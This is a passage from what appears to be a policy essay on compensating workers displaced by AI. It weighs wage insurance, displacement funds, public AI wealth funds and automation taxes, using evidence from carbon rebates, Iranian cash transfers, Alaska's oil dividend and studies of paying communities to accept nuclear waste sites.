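Hyman, with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, tested the insurance by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit of 50. Leibenluft reports that eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17% during the first two years, but the difference then faded to zero. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,000 more in total. The government got back more than the insurance cost, even before counting any savings on disability benefits.

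This is a strong result for a payment to losers, since most compensation costs the public money. But the workers studied were about 50 and had lost jobs to foreign trade, and a 30-year-old copywriter displaced by AI might respond differently. The study measured only work and pay, so it does not show whether wage insurance changed how workers voted or viewed trade.

The old limits would also work badly for people who lose jobs to AI. A designer whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would get nothing, because the new job pays more than the $50,000 limit. If Congress removed that limit but kept the $10,000 maximum payment, the designer would recover a sixth of the $60,000 lost over two years. And wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find another job. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) argues for insurance that encourages people back to work if AI causes only brief unemployment,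 and for an income guarantee if jobs become permanently scarce. She notes that research generally finds that generous support has only limited effects on people's willingness to work, and that those effects would matter less if there were few jobs to take.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

In 2025 and 2026, think tanks, researchers and an AI company proposed new benefits for workers displaced by AI. They disagree mainly over whether a worker should have to show that AI caused the job loss.

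*We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (AI Frontiers, 2025) proposes AI displacement insurance, the most direct descendant of the trade programme, for employees, freelancers and gig workers who lose work to AI. Everyone would have to contribute, and companies that used more AI would pay more. The size and length of the benefit would depend on a worker's previous earnings, chances of finding another job and need for retraining. The proposal sets no standard duration and gives no cost estimate.

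*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes a system that would support workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Workers could choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or similar organisation. The chosen fund would pay benefits, arrange training and help with the search for work. The plan is partly intended to strengthen unions by bringing them into contact with workers who have never belonged to one.

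Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants a national unemployment system with a guaranteed minimum benefit, wider eligibility and longer payments when layoffs rise sharply. The think tank also calls for federal wage insurance.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | How long benefits last | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displacement insurance | Workers displaced by AI, including freelancers | Varies with the worker's prospects and training | Workers, employers, and heavy users of AI |
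| Solidarity Insurance | Workers who lose a job and choose a union-run fund | Set within the unemployment insurance system | Workers, employers and federal subsidies |
| Third Way's national system | A wider group of unemployed workers than now | Longer when layoffs spike | Employers, under revised tax rules |

The economist Robert Litan was promoting wage insurance long before the current AI boom. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers about half the difference between their old and new wages, whatever the cause of the layoff. Payments would last for up to two years after the layoff and be capped at $10,000 a year. They expected the program to cost a few billion dollars a year. Litan has now estimated the cost of a scheme aimed at disruption from AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

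The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the research organisation that published Leibenluft's history of the trade programme, released its own plan in November 2026. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace does not justify delay. Leibenluft's earlier paper favours a much higher minimum of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face particular harm from AI. He thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who loses a job to AI far more than a low-paid worker who loses one for another reason.

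### The price of asking about the cause

AI displacement insurance would probably repeat the trade programme's worst problem. An official would have to decide whether AI had displaced the worker, which is likely to be harder than tracing an import, and then judge the worker's chances of finding another job and what training they would need. Each judgement takes time and may lead to an appeal. The trade programme's record suggests that many claimants would wait months, and that a new administration could drastically change the approval rate without changing the law.

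Dropping the question makes the scheme more expensive. Goldman Sachs's count of AI-attributed layoffs comes to about 60,000 a year. If each of those workers received an extra $15,000, the bill would be $900 million, or around $6 for every American with a job. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year for all reasons. If only a tenth of them claimed the same $15,000, it would cost $30 billion. (Layoffs on a much larger scale would make either version far more expensive.)

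Even so, several proposals accept the extra cost. As the trade programme expired, the Progressive Policy Institute argued that Congress should renew it without the trade test. President Richard Nixon had made a similar proposal in 1973, to phase out the programme and pay higher unemployment benefits to everyone. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, in the online magazine *The Argument*, argues against special programmes for AI.

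A government could reduce the cost by paying everyone a modest benefit immediately and adding more for workers with larger losses. Wage insurance suits this approach well because officials need only the old and new wages, which are already in payroll records. They can pay within weeks, without having to question the former employer's customers.

Fraud is a real objection to paying benefits quickly. During the pandemic, American states paid unemployment claims with few checks, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion. But checking identity and past wages is much quicker than investigating why a job disappeared, so a government can prevent a lot of fraud without making people wait five months.

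### Who would claim, and who would be left out

Unemployment insurance can't reduce resistance among workers who never receive it, and only about three in ten unemployed Americans collect it. Some of the rest have worked too little to qualify or have used up their benefits, and others don't apply, often because they assume they are ineligible. The rules also vary greatly between states. Florida long paid no more than $275 a week for 12 weeks, which would cover little of a programmer's rent. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* warns against relying on this system by itself.

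Unions could help more displaced workers claim benefits. Local branches submitted 12% of the trade petitions that Balcazar and Lee studied, and probably helped with many more. But the same study suggests that workers hear about failures through their union too. If a union-run fund paid late, union members would soon know, and they might blame the union as well as the government.

In 2007 Sweden's government raised the fees for union-run unemployment funds and tied them more closely to unemployment among each fund's members, and hundreds of thousands of people left. A fund for an occupation exposed to AI could lose members in the same way. If it had 100,000 members and paid $20,000 a year to each one who was out of work, each working member would have to contribute about $620 a year at 3% unemployment and about $3,530 at 15%. At the higher rate, the members with the safest jobs would have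 a strong reason to leave. Hertel-Fernandez's plan guards against this by having the state transfer enough money to cover the benefits, so taxpayers would carry much of the risk.

The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the plan, reports that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. That is a reasonable sign that voters would accept such a fund, but it does not show that the fund would make displaced workers less resistant to AI.

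Another way to avoid judging individual claims is to tie benefits to the national unemployment rate. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises proposals of this sort from the AI company Anthropic. With unemployment around 5%, Anthropic recommends wage insurance and training grants, among other things. At around 10%, it would add longer and more uniform unemployment benefits that start automatically.

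An automatic rule doesn't require Congress to act in a crisis, and it is much harder for a hostile administration to obstruct than a petition system. But the national unemployment rate can stay low while many people in one occupation lose their jobs. American unemployment has reached 10% in only three recessions since the Second World War. While it stays near its present level, the 10% rule would not extend benefits for laid-off designers. A rule based on layoffs in each occupation would help them sooner, but officials would have to decide whether someone who did two kinds of work counted as a designer.

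Freelancers are even harder to cover. An illustrator whose commissions fall from $50,000 to $30,000 a year has lost as much as many laid-off employees, but there is no single date when the job ended. AI displacement insurance would in principle include freelancers, but the fund would have to distinguish a collapse in demand from a slow year or a decision to work less. An illustrator could also delay sending invoices to make the drop look bigger. Averaging several years of tax returns would limit this kind of manipulation, but the money would arrive long after the work had gone.

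Insurance also does nothing for the young people whom firms stop recruiting, because they have no previous wage for the government to replace.

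## Dividends and ownership stakes for the whole public

A payment to every adult would reach young people whom firms stop recruiting and freelancers who can't name a date when their work ended. Nobody would have to prove a loss, so payments wouldn't be delayed by investigations. The best-known version is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Other versions pay a dividend from a public fund or give people shares. Because every voter benefits, a later government might find such payments harder to cancel than a programme for a small minority. But people who lose heavily would each receive much less than they would from a programme limited to those who lose out.

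### Dividing the same budget two ways

The $30 billion a year in the earlier example would give $15,000 to each of 2 million laid-off workers. It would give about $111 to each of the roughly 270 million American adults. A graphic designer whose pay has fallen by $30,000 would recover half of a year's loss from the targeted scheme and less than 0.4% from the universal one. Giving every adult $15,000 would cost about $4 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends.

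A universal payment is therefore a poor way to persuade a taxi driver with an acceptance price of $25,000. It may do more to win over the much larger number of voters who expect to lose little or nothing from AI but are uneasy about it.

### Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland

In 2019 Canada's federal government put a charge on fuel in provinces that had no equivalent, and returned about 90% of the revenue to households there. A family's rebate depended on its size, not on how much fuel it burned. By 2024 an Ontario family of four received C$1,120 a year. The independent Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that the average household got back more than it paid in the charge, although estimates that included the effect on jobs and investment income were less favourable.

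For a 2022 study of the scheme, Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle, Kathryn Harrison and Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the charge began. Many respondents did not know about the rebate or underestimated it, and their opinions followed party loyalty more than what they stood to gain. When the researchers told people the true amount of their own rebate, support did not rise and may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters.

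The payments were also easier to miss than the price of petrol, which drivers saw every week. They first came as a credit on the annual tax return. Quarterly bank deposits replaced the credit in 2022, but some banks labelled them so vaguely that recipients couldn't tell what they were for.

Canada's Conservatives campaigned for years to "axe the tax". In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April. The last rebate went out on 22 April, and six days later Carney's party won the election. Tens of millions of people lived in households that had received the rebate, but no strong movement formed to save it. A family that received C$1,120 and paid C$900 in higher prices was only C$220 better off, so it had little reason to fight for the rebate even if it knew the figures.

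Switzerland has charged for carbon in heating fuels since 2008 and returns about two-thirds of the revenue. Each resident gets an equal share as a discount on their health insurance bill, recently around 60 francs a year. Mildenberger and colleagues found that few Swiss residents knew about the rebate, though telling them how much they received modestly increased support. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a law that would have allowed a higher charge. The existing charge has survived, perhaps less because of the rebate than because it doesn't apply to petrol and so gives drivers no reason to resent it.

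### Iran's cash transfers

Iran's payments were much larger and arrived before the loss. For decades the government had sold fuel at a fraction of its market value. When it introduced petrol rationing at a few hours' notice in 2007, protesters burned petrol stations. Before cutting the subsidies in December 2010, the government opened bank accounts for most households and deposited money that they could see but not withdraw until prices rose. The accounts worked much like escrow, except that the government controlled them.

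The price of rationed petrol then rose fourfold, and the price of rationed diesel rose about ninefold. Each person received 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei calculated that the transfers initially exceeded a quarter of the median household's income. They also found no sign that the money made people work less overall.

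Little unrest followed, but this doesn't clearly show that the cash prevented it. The government had violently suppressed mass protests the year before, and it put police on the streets when prices rose. Iranians may have been afraid to protest as well as satisfied with the money.

Inflation then eroded most of the payment's value. By 2019 the same 455,000 rials were worth about $4 at the market exchange rate. A dividend fixed in money terms can thus lose its purpose without any politician voting to cut it. In November of that year the government raised petrol prices overnight by at least 50%, and the new payments it promised to about 60 million people began only after the increase. Protests spread across the country, and Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths as security forces suppressed them. Sanctions had also made Iranians poorer by then, so the timing of the payments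 was not the only difference from 2010.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue in a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The first payment was $1,000. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could spend some of those earnings on public services, and about 83% said no.

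Falling oil prices later caused a deficit in Alaska's state budget. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto because the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has usually approved less. The 2025 dividend was again $1,000, which buys about as much as $300 did in 1982.

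Politicians have repeatedly cut Alaska's dividend, but none has managed to abolish it in more than 40 years. The fund is safer, since spending its principal would require a change to the state constitution. Alaska is weaker evidence on whether payments reduce resistance, because most Alaskans already wanted the oil industry and the state never needed the dividend to persuade them to accept a loss.

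### The AI proposals of 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI first suggested a government stake in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The idea reached Congress on 18 June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales.

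Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block company decisions it considered harmful. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it.

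AI companies have discussed giving up much less than the 50% of shares in Sanders's bill. In July, OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, and hoped that other AI companies would do the same (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026)). NBC Palm Springs (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion and reported that executives had suggested copying Alaska's fund. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders proposes for his fund, each American would get about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave up 5% of its shares, each American would get around $100 a year. Alaska can pay $1,000 because its fund holds more than $100,000 per resident.

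President Trump told reporters in June that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). A few days later he said he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, and predicted, "I think it'll make it very popular" (Huamani, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). He came close to openly offering the public money for its acceptance. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump favored shares over cash payments.

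A bill from three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, would tax large AI companies at either 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that language models process) or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. The rates would rise automatically as unemployment climbed above 5%. The revenue would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care (Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

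Anthropic (2026) proposes giving people investment accounts before they need them. The government has begun opening accounts for newborns, and the company wants to extend these to young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then to everyone of working age. AI company shares could provide some of the money, and owners could withdraw it to retrain or move. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At a 6% return, $1,000 takes 18 years to become about $2,850.

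Anthropic lists basic income and public wealth funds only as possible responses if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says it is not ready to advocate either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that a lasting fall in the demand for labour might require "mechanisms such as universal basic income". Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

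| Proposal | Main backers | What people would get | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% stock tax and wealth fund | Bernie Sanders | At first, over $1,000 a year each | Introduced in June, not enacted |
| 5% company stakes | OpenAI; Trump has shown interest | Undecided: a dividend or shares in accounts | Preliminary talks reported in July |
| Token or revenue tax | Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Publicly funded jobs | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
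| Wider investment accounts | Anthropic | A personal account, possibly with AI shares | Still a proposal |
| Basic income if work becomes scarce | Amodei | A regular payment | Anthropic has pledged $200 million for research on economic policies |

By October the wealth fund was still only an "idea that's been circulating" (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). Mollenkamp thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the token tax bill faces the same obstacle. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Even OpenAI's voluntary offer would probably need an act of Congress.

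### What the polls show

In June 2026 the survey firm Verasight asked a nationally representative sample of 1,690 American adults about transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund. Support was 69%, or 64% when the question linked the policy to Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

Judging by these figures, a stock transfer would probably be popular, but they don't show that it would make AI popular. In the same poll, 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of risky AI systems, so many people apparently want both a share of the profits and the power to stop the companies. Opinions may also change once opponents start campaigning. Canada's rebate also sounded attractive, but years of argument about petrol prices made it a liability.

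A survey experiment that offered people a local data centre or driverless taxis, with or without a dividend, would give a rough idea of how much the dividend could increase acceptance.

### Yearly payments and shares as promises

A yearly payment funded by taxes is simple to understand and can start quickly, but losers have to trust each new legislature to pay for it. A fund that already owns shares doesn't depend on next year's taxes, so in that respect it resembles payment up front.

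However, a government can cut the dividend even when the public owns the fund. Alaska's legislature reduced residents' payments while leaving the fund's principal intact. Shares in a person's own account are probably safer, because a government would have to take them from millions of named owners. But people who can withdraw money early may have spent it by the time they lose their jobs to AI.

Shares also tie the payment to the companies' success. This could suit an illustrator who loses her commissions as AI companies' profits rise. But if competition drives down the price of AI, she could lose her work while the companies earn little, leaving her with a small dividend. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but its dividend would still shrink.

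Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict one of the company's models. That interest could reduce official resistance to AI for the wrong reason. The 50% tax would also create new losers, including pension funds that hold AI shares, and they would probably challenge it in court.

Another option is to give ownership to the communities burdened by data centres. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* suggests that companies seeking major federal permits and support for data centres should give some of their computing capacity to a local pool. Schools and small businesses could then use it at below-market prices. This would put more of the benefit near the people who can oppose a building permit, but it wouldn't reduce the noise from cooling fans.

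### Whether an automation tax would do more

Dividends and basic income do not change employers' incentive to replace workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition makes firms automate more than is in their own interest, because laid-off workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the wage savings, but its rivals bear most of the loss in customer spending.

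Suppose ten identical firms employ people at $50,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $15,000, a saving of $35,000. New jobs and benefits replace 30% of a dismissed worker's pay, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each dismissal reduces the ten firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000, or $17,500. The firm that dismissed the worker loses only a tenth of that, $1,750.

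Suppose the easiest job costs almost nothing to automate and the hardest costs $50,000, with the rest spread evenly between. Each firm keeps automating until the next job would cost more than its own gain of $33,250, so it replaces 66.5% of its workers. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the sales lost by all of them and stop at 35%. Compared with no automation, profit per original job would be about $3,060 higher under the agreement, but only about $580 higher when each firm acts alone. A firm that held back alone would earn less, because it would give up some of its own gains and still lose sales when its rivals dismissed their workers.

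A basic income would leave the share of jobs automated at 66.5%. Workers receive it whether or not they have been dismissed, so each dismissal still saves the firm $35,000 and costs it $1,750 in sales. If the law made all ten firms give half their profits to workers, that share would fall only to 65.5%. A tax of $15,750 per automated job, equal to the sales the other nine firms lose from each dismissal, would reduce it to 35%.

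Benefits for displaced workers, by contrast, would reduce excess automation, because each dismissal would hurt sales less. If benefits raised the share of lost pay that is replaced from 30% to 60%, firms' automation would rise slightly, to 68%, but the best level for firms as a group would rise more, to 50%. The excess would fall from 31.5 percentage points to 18.

The example depends heavily on how much of their pay workers spend on the products of the firms that automate. The example's figure of half is far too high for most single industries, since a call-centre clerk spends very little on what the call centre's clients sell. At 5%, the ten firms would automate about 70% of the jobs when 66.5% was best for them, so a tax would have little to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that looking at one industry understates the problem, because dismissed clerks also spend less in every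 other industry.

Across a whole economy, though, a central bank can respond to weak spending. In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), automation can also cause a slump by moving income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, however, the result is a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before. This weakens the argument for taxing automation because it reduces spending. But keeping everyone employed would raise inflation at first, and interest rates might later fall to zero, leaving no room for further cuts.

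Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidizing employment, or taxing it less, to help the central bank. In the example with ten firms, a subsidy of $15,750 for each job kept would discourage automation exactly as much as the tax, but it would cost the government money instead of raising it.

The token tax before Congress is far too small to have this effect. If a firm pays $15,000 a year for AI to do one job and the supplier passes on the full 3%, the tax adds $450 to the price, compared with the $15,750 in the example. The token tax would also apply to AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing them. A tax on automated jobs would avoid that, but officials would have to decide which jobs AI had replaced, much as trade investigators had to decide which layoffs imports had caused. Officials would also need to stop firms from moving the work abroad.

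At its starting rates, the token tax is mainly a way to raise money. The bill spends the revenue on public jobs, so a laid-off copywriter would benefit directly only if she were willing and able to take one, for example in construction or elder care.

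## Losses that money does not replace

A laid-off copywriter who takes a public job in elder care may earn as much as before and still miss her old work. People may turn down a generous offer because they have lost standing or purpose as well as pay, because the offer looks like a bribe, or because they mainly want someone powerful to take their side. The bargaining formula leaves out these reasons because it counts every loss as a sum of money, which implies that a large enough payment would always end resistance.

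### What people would want for giving up their jobs

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, adds the non-monetary loss to the calculation. A worker who earns M would leave voluntarily for a guaranteed income of

T = M + (W − H)/a

Here W is the satisfaction that the job gives through purpose, companionship and standing, H is the same kind of satisfaction that the worker would find outside it, and a is the satisfaction from an extra dollar. An illustrator who earns $50,000 a year and values drawing for a living at another $8,000 would need $58,000 a year to be as well off without the job. If the government replaces only her salary, she is still $8,000 a year worse off. The second term can also be negative, so a colleague who hates the deadlines might accept $40,000 a year to leave.

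Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026 to find out how common such attachments are. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Workers rated the importance of factors like pay, learning, belonging and recognition, and Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by their strongest motive. A third valued the work for its own sake, 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for the company of other people, and 17% for status. These shares hardly varied with income.

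The 26% figure probably understates how much pay matters. About a third of the workers gave their top score to two or three motives, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those motives was least common. Many people who cared as much about pay as about purpose therefore ended up in a non-monetary group.

The survey then offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary, with benefits preserved, and rising in steps of 10 points to 120%. A slight majority would have left for 80%, and about three-quarters for their full salary, but a fifth would have stayed even at 120%. In India, where the online sample was mostly graduates, 29% refused every offer, compared with 16 to 18% in the other three countries. People who valued the work for its own sake refused most often (23%), and those who worked mainly for pay refused least often (14%). Expected raises don't seem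 to explain the refusals, because the youngest workers, who had the most years of raises ahead of them, asked for the least.

These choices were hypothetical, so respondents had nothing to lose by telling a pollster that no amount of money would be enough. The question was also about leaving a job by choice. A clerk who would happily retire on 80% of her salary might still be furious if her employer replaced her with software and paid her the same 80%.

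Jacobs concludes that income support may be necessary but insufficient. That describes the fifth who refused better than the majority, who would have left for less than they earned. For most of these workers, the problem may be that real schemes pay far too little. American wage insurance, for example, paid at most $10,000 in total.

### Status and populist voting

The political scientist Thomas Kurer argued in 2020 that fear of losing status leads some workers to support right-wing populist parties. In surveys that followed the same people over many years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Kurer found that these parties did best among people still in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators. If such workers feared for their status, that would help explain why Gingrich found that compensation did little to weaken populist voting among them.

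However, people in declining occupations also have reason to worry about their future pay. Separating the two fears would require studying workers whose income was safe but whose standing was falling. The New York printers, who had jobs for life but watched their craft disappear, would have been ideal.

Jacobs's survey offers only limited support for the status explanation. Workers who cared most about status asked for the least money to quit. Among those who accepted an offer, half would have left for 60% of their salary, and 55% of the whole group said they would use a guaranteed income to look for other paid work or start a business. They may have seen it as a chance to find recognition elsewhere. They were not significantly more likely than other workers to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party, and within each of the four groups, this intention did not rise significantly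 with the belief that AI would take their job.

But people can care about status without having lost it. Jacobs also found that workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, and that this link was stronger among those with non-monetary motives. This is an association, and people who are generally pessimistic may expect AI to harm both jobs and politics.

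### Payments that look like bribes

In 1993 the Swiss authorities were considering Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland, as a site for storing low- and medium-level nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in the area, and about 51% said they would accept the site. Interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500. Acceptance fell to about 25%. When the interviewers raised the offer, almost everyone who had refused still refused.

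Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) attributed the fall to a loss of civic duty. Some residents had been willing to accept the waste because it had to go somewhere. Once they were offered money, they no longer saw acceptance as a public service, and the sum was too small to persuade them as a business deal. The payment may still have won over a few opponents. If, out of every 100 residents, it persuaded 5 of the 49 opponents, it must have driven away 31 of the 51 supporters to bring acceptance down to 25%.

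The study was small, and the choice was hypothetical. Since the interviewers asked everyone both questions in the same order, some people may have changed their answer because the second question made them suspicious. A better test would randomly offer money to some people and not to others. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) ran such a test for *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?* in Germany, where new lines have to carry wind power from the north to the rest of the country. They asked 6,568 people how they would vote in a referendum on an overhead line near their home. Some heard of no payment, some that each household would receive a yearly sum, and some that the money would go to the community, which would have to spend it on nature and landscape.

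| Yearly offer per household | In favour if the household is paid | In favour if the community is paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| €250 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| €500 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Only the falls for household payments of €100 and €250 were statistically significant. Both were about 5 points, a fifth of the Swiss fall, and they lost significance when Simora and colleagues left out city residents, who are unlikely to have a power line built near them. The journal version, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2020), concludes more cautiously that personal payments "may have a negative effect".

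Among the people who were offered money but voted against the line, only 10% said the sum was too low. About 37% took the offer as a sign that the line would do harm, and 54% did not want the landscape spoiled. A payment can therefore backfire by making people wonder what harm they are being paid to accept, even if it does not offend their sense of duty.

Other studies have had mixed results. In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Willingness to accept the site depended more on perceived danger to future generations and trust in the Department of Energy. But in a 2022 randomised experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives could help overcome local opposition to nuclear waste.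 The studies suggest that modest payments often do little to increase acceptance and sometimes reduce it slightly, so the halving of support in Switzerland looks exceptional.

Payments are probably less likely to erode a sense of civic duty in the case of AI, because there is often little such duty to erode. Few taxi drivers, for example, feel a duty to make way for robotaxis.

### Payments to towns that host data centres

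Data centres are a closer parallel to nuclear waste and power lines, because a few neighbours bear the burdens of something that serves people elsewhere. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. Companies usually offer tax revenue and jobs, but residents see little of either. According to Pew Research Center figures quoted in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), 38% of Americans think data centres raise home energy costs, and 30% think they make life worse for people nearby. Only 6% see a benefit on either count. A survey by Airedale, which sells cooling equipment to data centres and so has an interest in the result, found much more favourable attitudes.

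Miklian points out that some people who organise against a project want to keep it out altogether, some want time to examine it, and others want better terms. Money can satisfy only the last group. Companies and officials often negotiate in private before the public hears of a project, and residents who then learn of a payment can easily see it as hush money.

In Saline Township, Michigan, a payment did not end a dispute over a large data centre. The township board refused to rezone farmland for it in 2025, and the developer sued. In the settlement, the developer agreed to provide about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. Many residents kept protesting. The settlement undid the board's decision in their favour, and the money did not restore it. However, one case can't show how residents would have responded to an offer made before the lawsuit.

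German wind farms provide some evidence on payments to host towns. Clean Energy Wire's *The wind farm saves our swimming pool* describes ten case studies in which many residents remained critical despite the money, although one mayor said it had helped. Clean Energy Wire's *Lower local electricity prices could increase acceptance of onshore wind power expansion* reports an Octopus Energy survey in which support for turbines near people's homes was just over half, and 68% if local electricity became significantly cheaper. Octopus sells tariffs of this kind, which is a reason to be cautious about the figure.

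Still, a discount on electricity bills seems a promising way to compensate residents for data centres. It covers a loss they already complain about, and they would see it every month. If a data centre raised bills by $15 a month for 10,000 households, refunding the increase would cost $1.8 million a year, very little compared with the cost of a large data centre.

### Tariffs and the appeal of taking sides

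Some losers seem to reward a politician who fights for them even when they gain nothing materially. In 2018 and 2019, President Trump raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21%, promising to bring back manufacturing jobs. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) compared 722 American local labour markets by how heavily each depended on industries that the tariffs protected, and on industries that China and other countries hit with retaliatory tariffs. They followed employment until the end of 2023 and compared the presidential votes of 2020 and 2024 with that of 2016.

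By the end of 2023, the import tariffs had raised the average area's employment rate by an estimated 0.07 percentage points, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. Protected firms sold more, but much of the increase came from higher prices, and they increased spending on machinery more than on payroll. Yet the tariffs raised Trump's share of the vote by an average of 0.81 points (uncertainty range roughly 0.1 to 1.5). Autor and colleagues calculate that without this effect, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes.

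The government also compensated farmers for losses from foreign retaliation. Between late 2018 and early 2020 it paid them more than $23 billion, based mostly on how much land they planted and in which county. The payments matched the losses poorly. Farmers in North Dakota received a lot even though retaliation had hardly affected their main crops, and growers of the same crop could get very different sums in different counties.

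Through 2019, retaliatory tariffs reduced the average employment rate by about 0.07 points, and the farm payments offset only about 0.01 of that. The payments may have had more effect on votes. Areas that received more money swung further towards Trump, by an average of 0.04 points across the country. Retaliation cost him an estimated 0.07 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Earlier studies found that retaliation had cost Republicans substantial support in the 2018 midterm elections, when farmers had received less than a quarter of the money. The payments may have calmed farmers by 2020, but the job losses were also fading, and the studies measured exposure to the tariffs differently.

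The import tariffs won votes without creating jobs, so Autor and colleagues checked whether people had wrongly believed that they were benefiting. Residents of protected areas were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen. In a national poll in August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, but 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that voters were probably rewarding Trump for confronting China and trying to defend American jobs.

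This is an inference from the lack of other explanations, since no one asked voters in these areas why they had changed their minds. In the study, the estimated gain was 1.07 points in places that Chinese competition had hit hard in the 2000s and 0.46 points elsewhere. But the hard-hit places had more than twice as much tariff protection, which would by itself produce a gap of about that size, so the difference does not show that past losses made people respond more strongly to a given amount of protection.

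If the explanation is right, a government that pays displaced workers may still lose their votes to a rival who promises to fight the AI companies, even if the rival doesn't save any jobs.

### A say in the decision

People may object to how a decision was made as well as to what they lose by it, so giving them a part in the decision could be a form of compensation. Simora and colleagues recommend involving residents early in planning, and Kunreuther and colleagues suggest local control over how a waste site operates, but neither study tested these ideas. Spain's coal agreement combined negotiation with money, so the effect of the negotiation can't be separated from that of the money.

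In the 1940s, Lester Coch and John French ran an early test at a Virginia pyjama factory that was changing its workers' tasks. In a group that managers only informed of the change, output stayed low and 17% quit within 40 days. In groups that helped design the new jobs, output soon recovered and nobody quit. The groups were very small, though, and when French and two colleagues tried participation in a Norwegian shoe factory, it made no difference to output.

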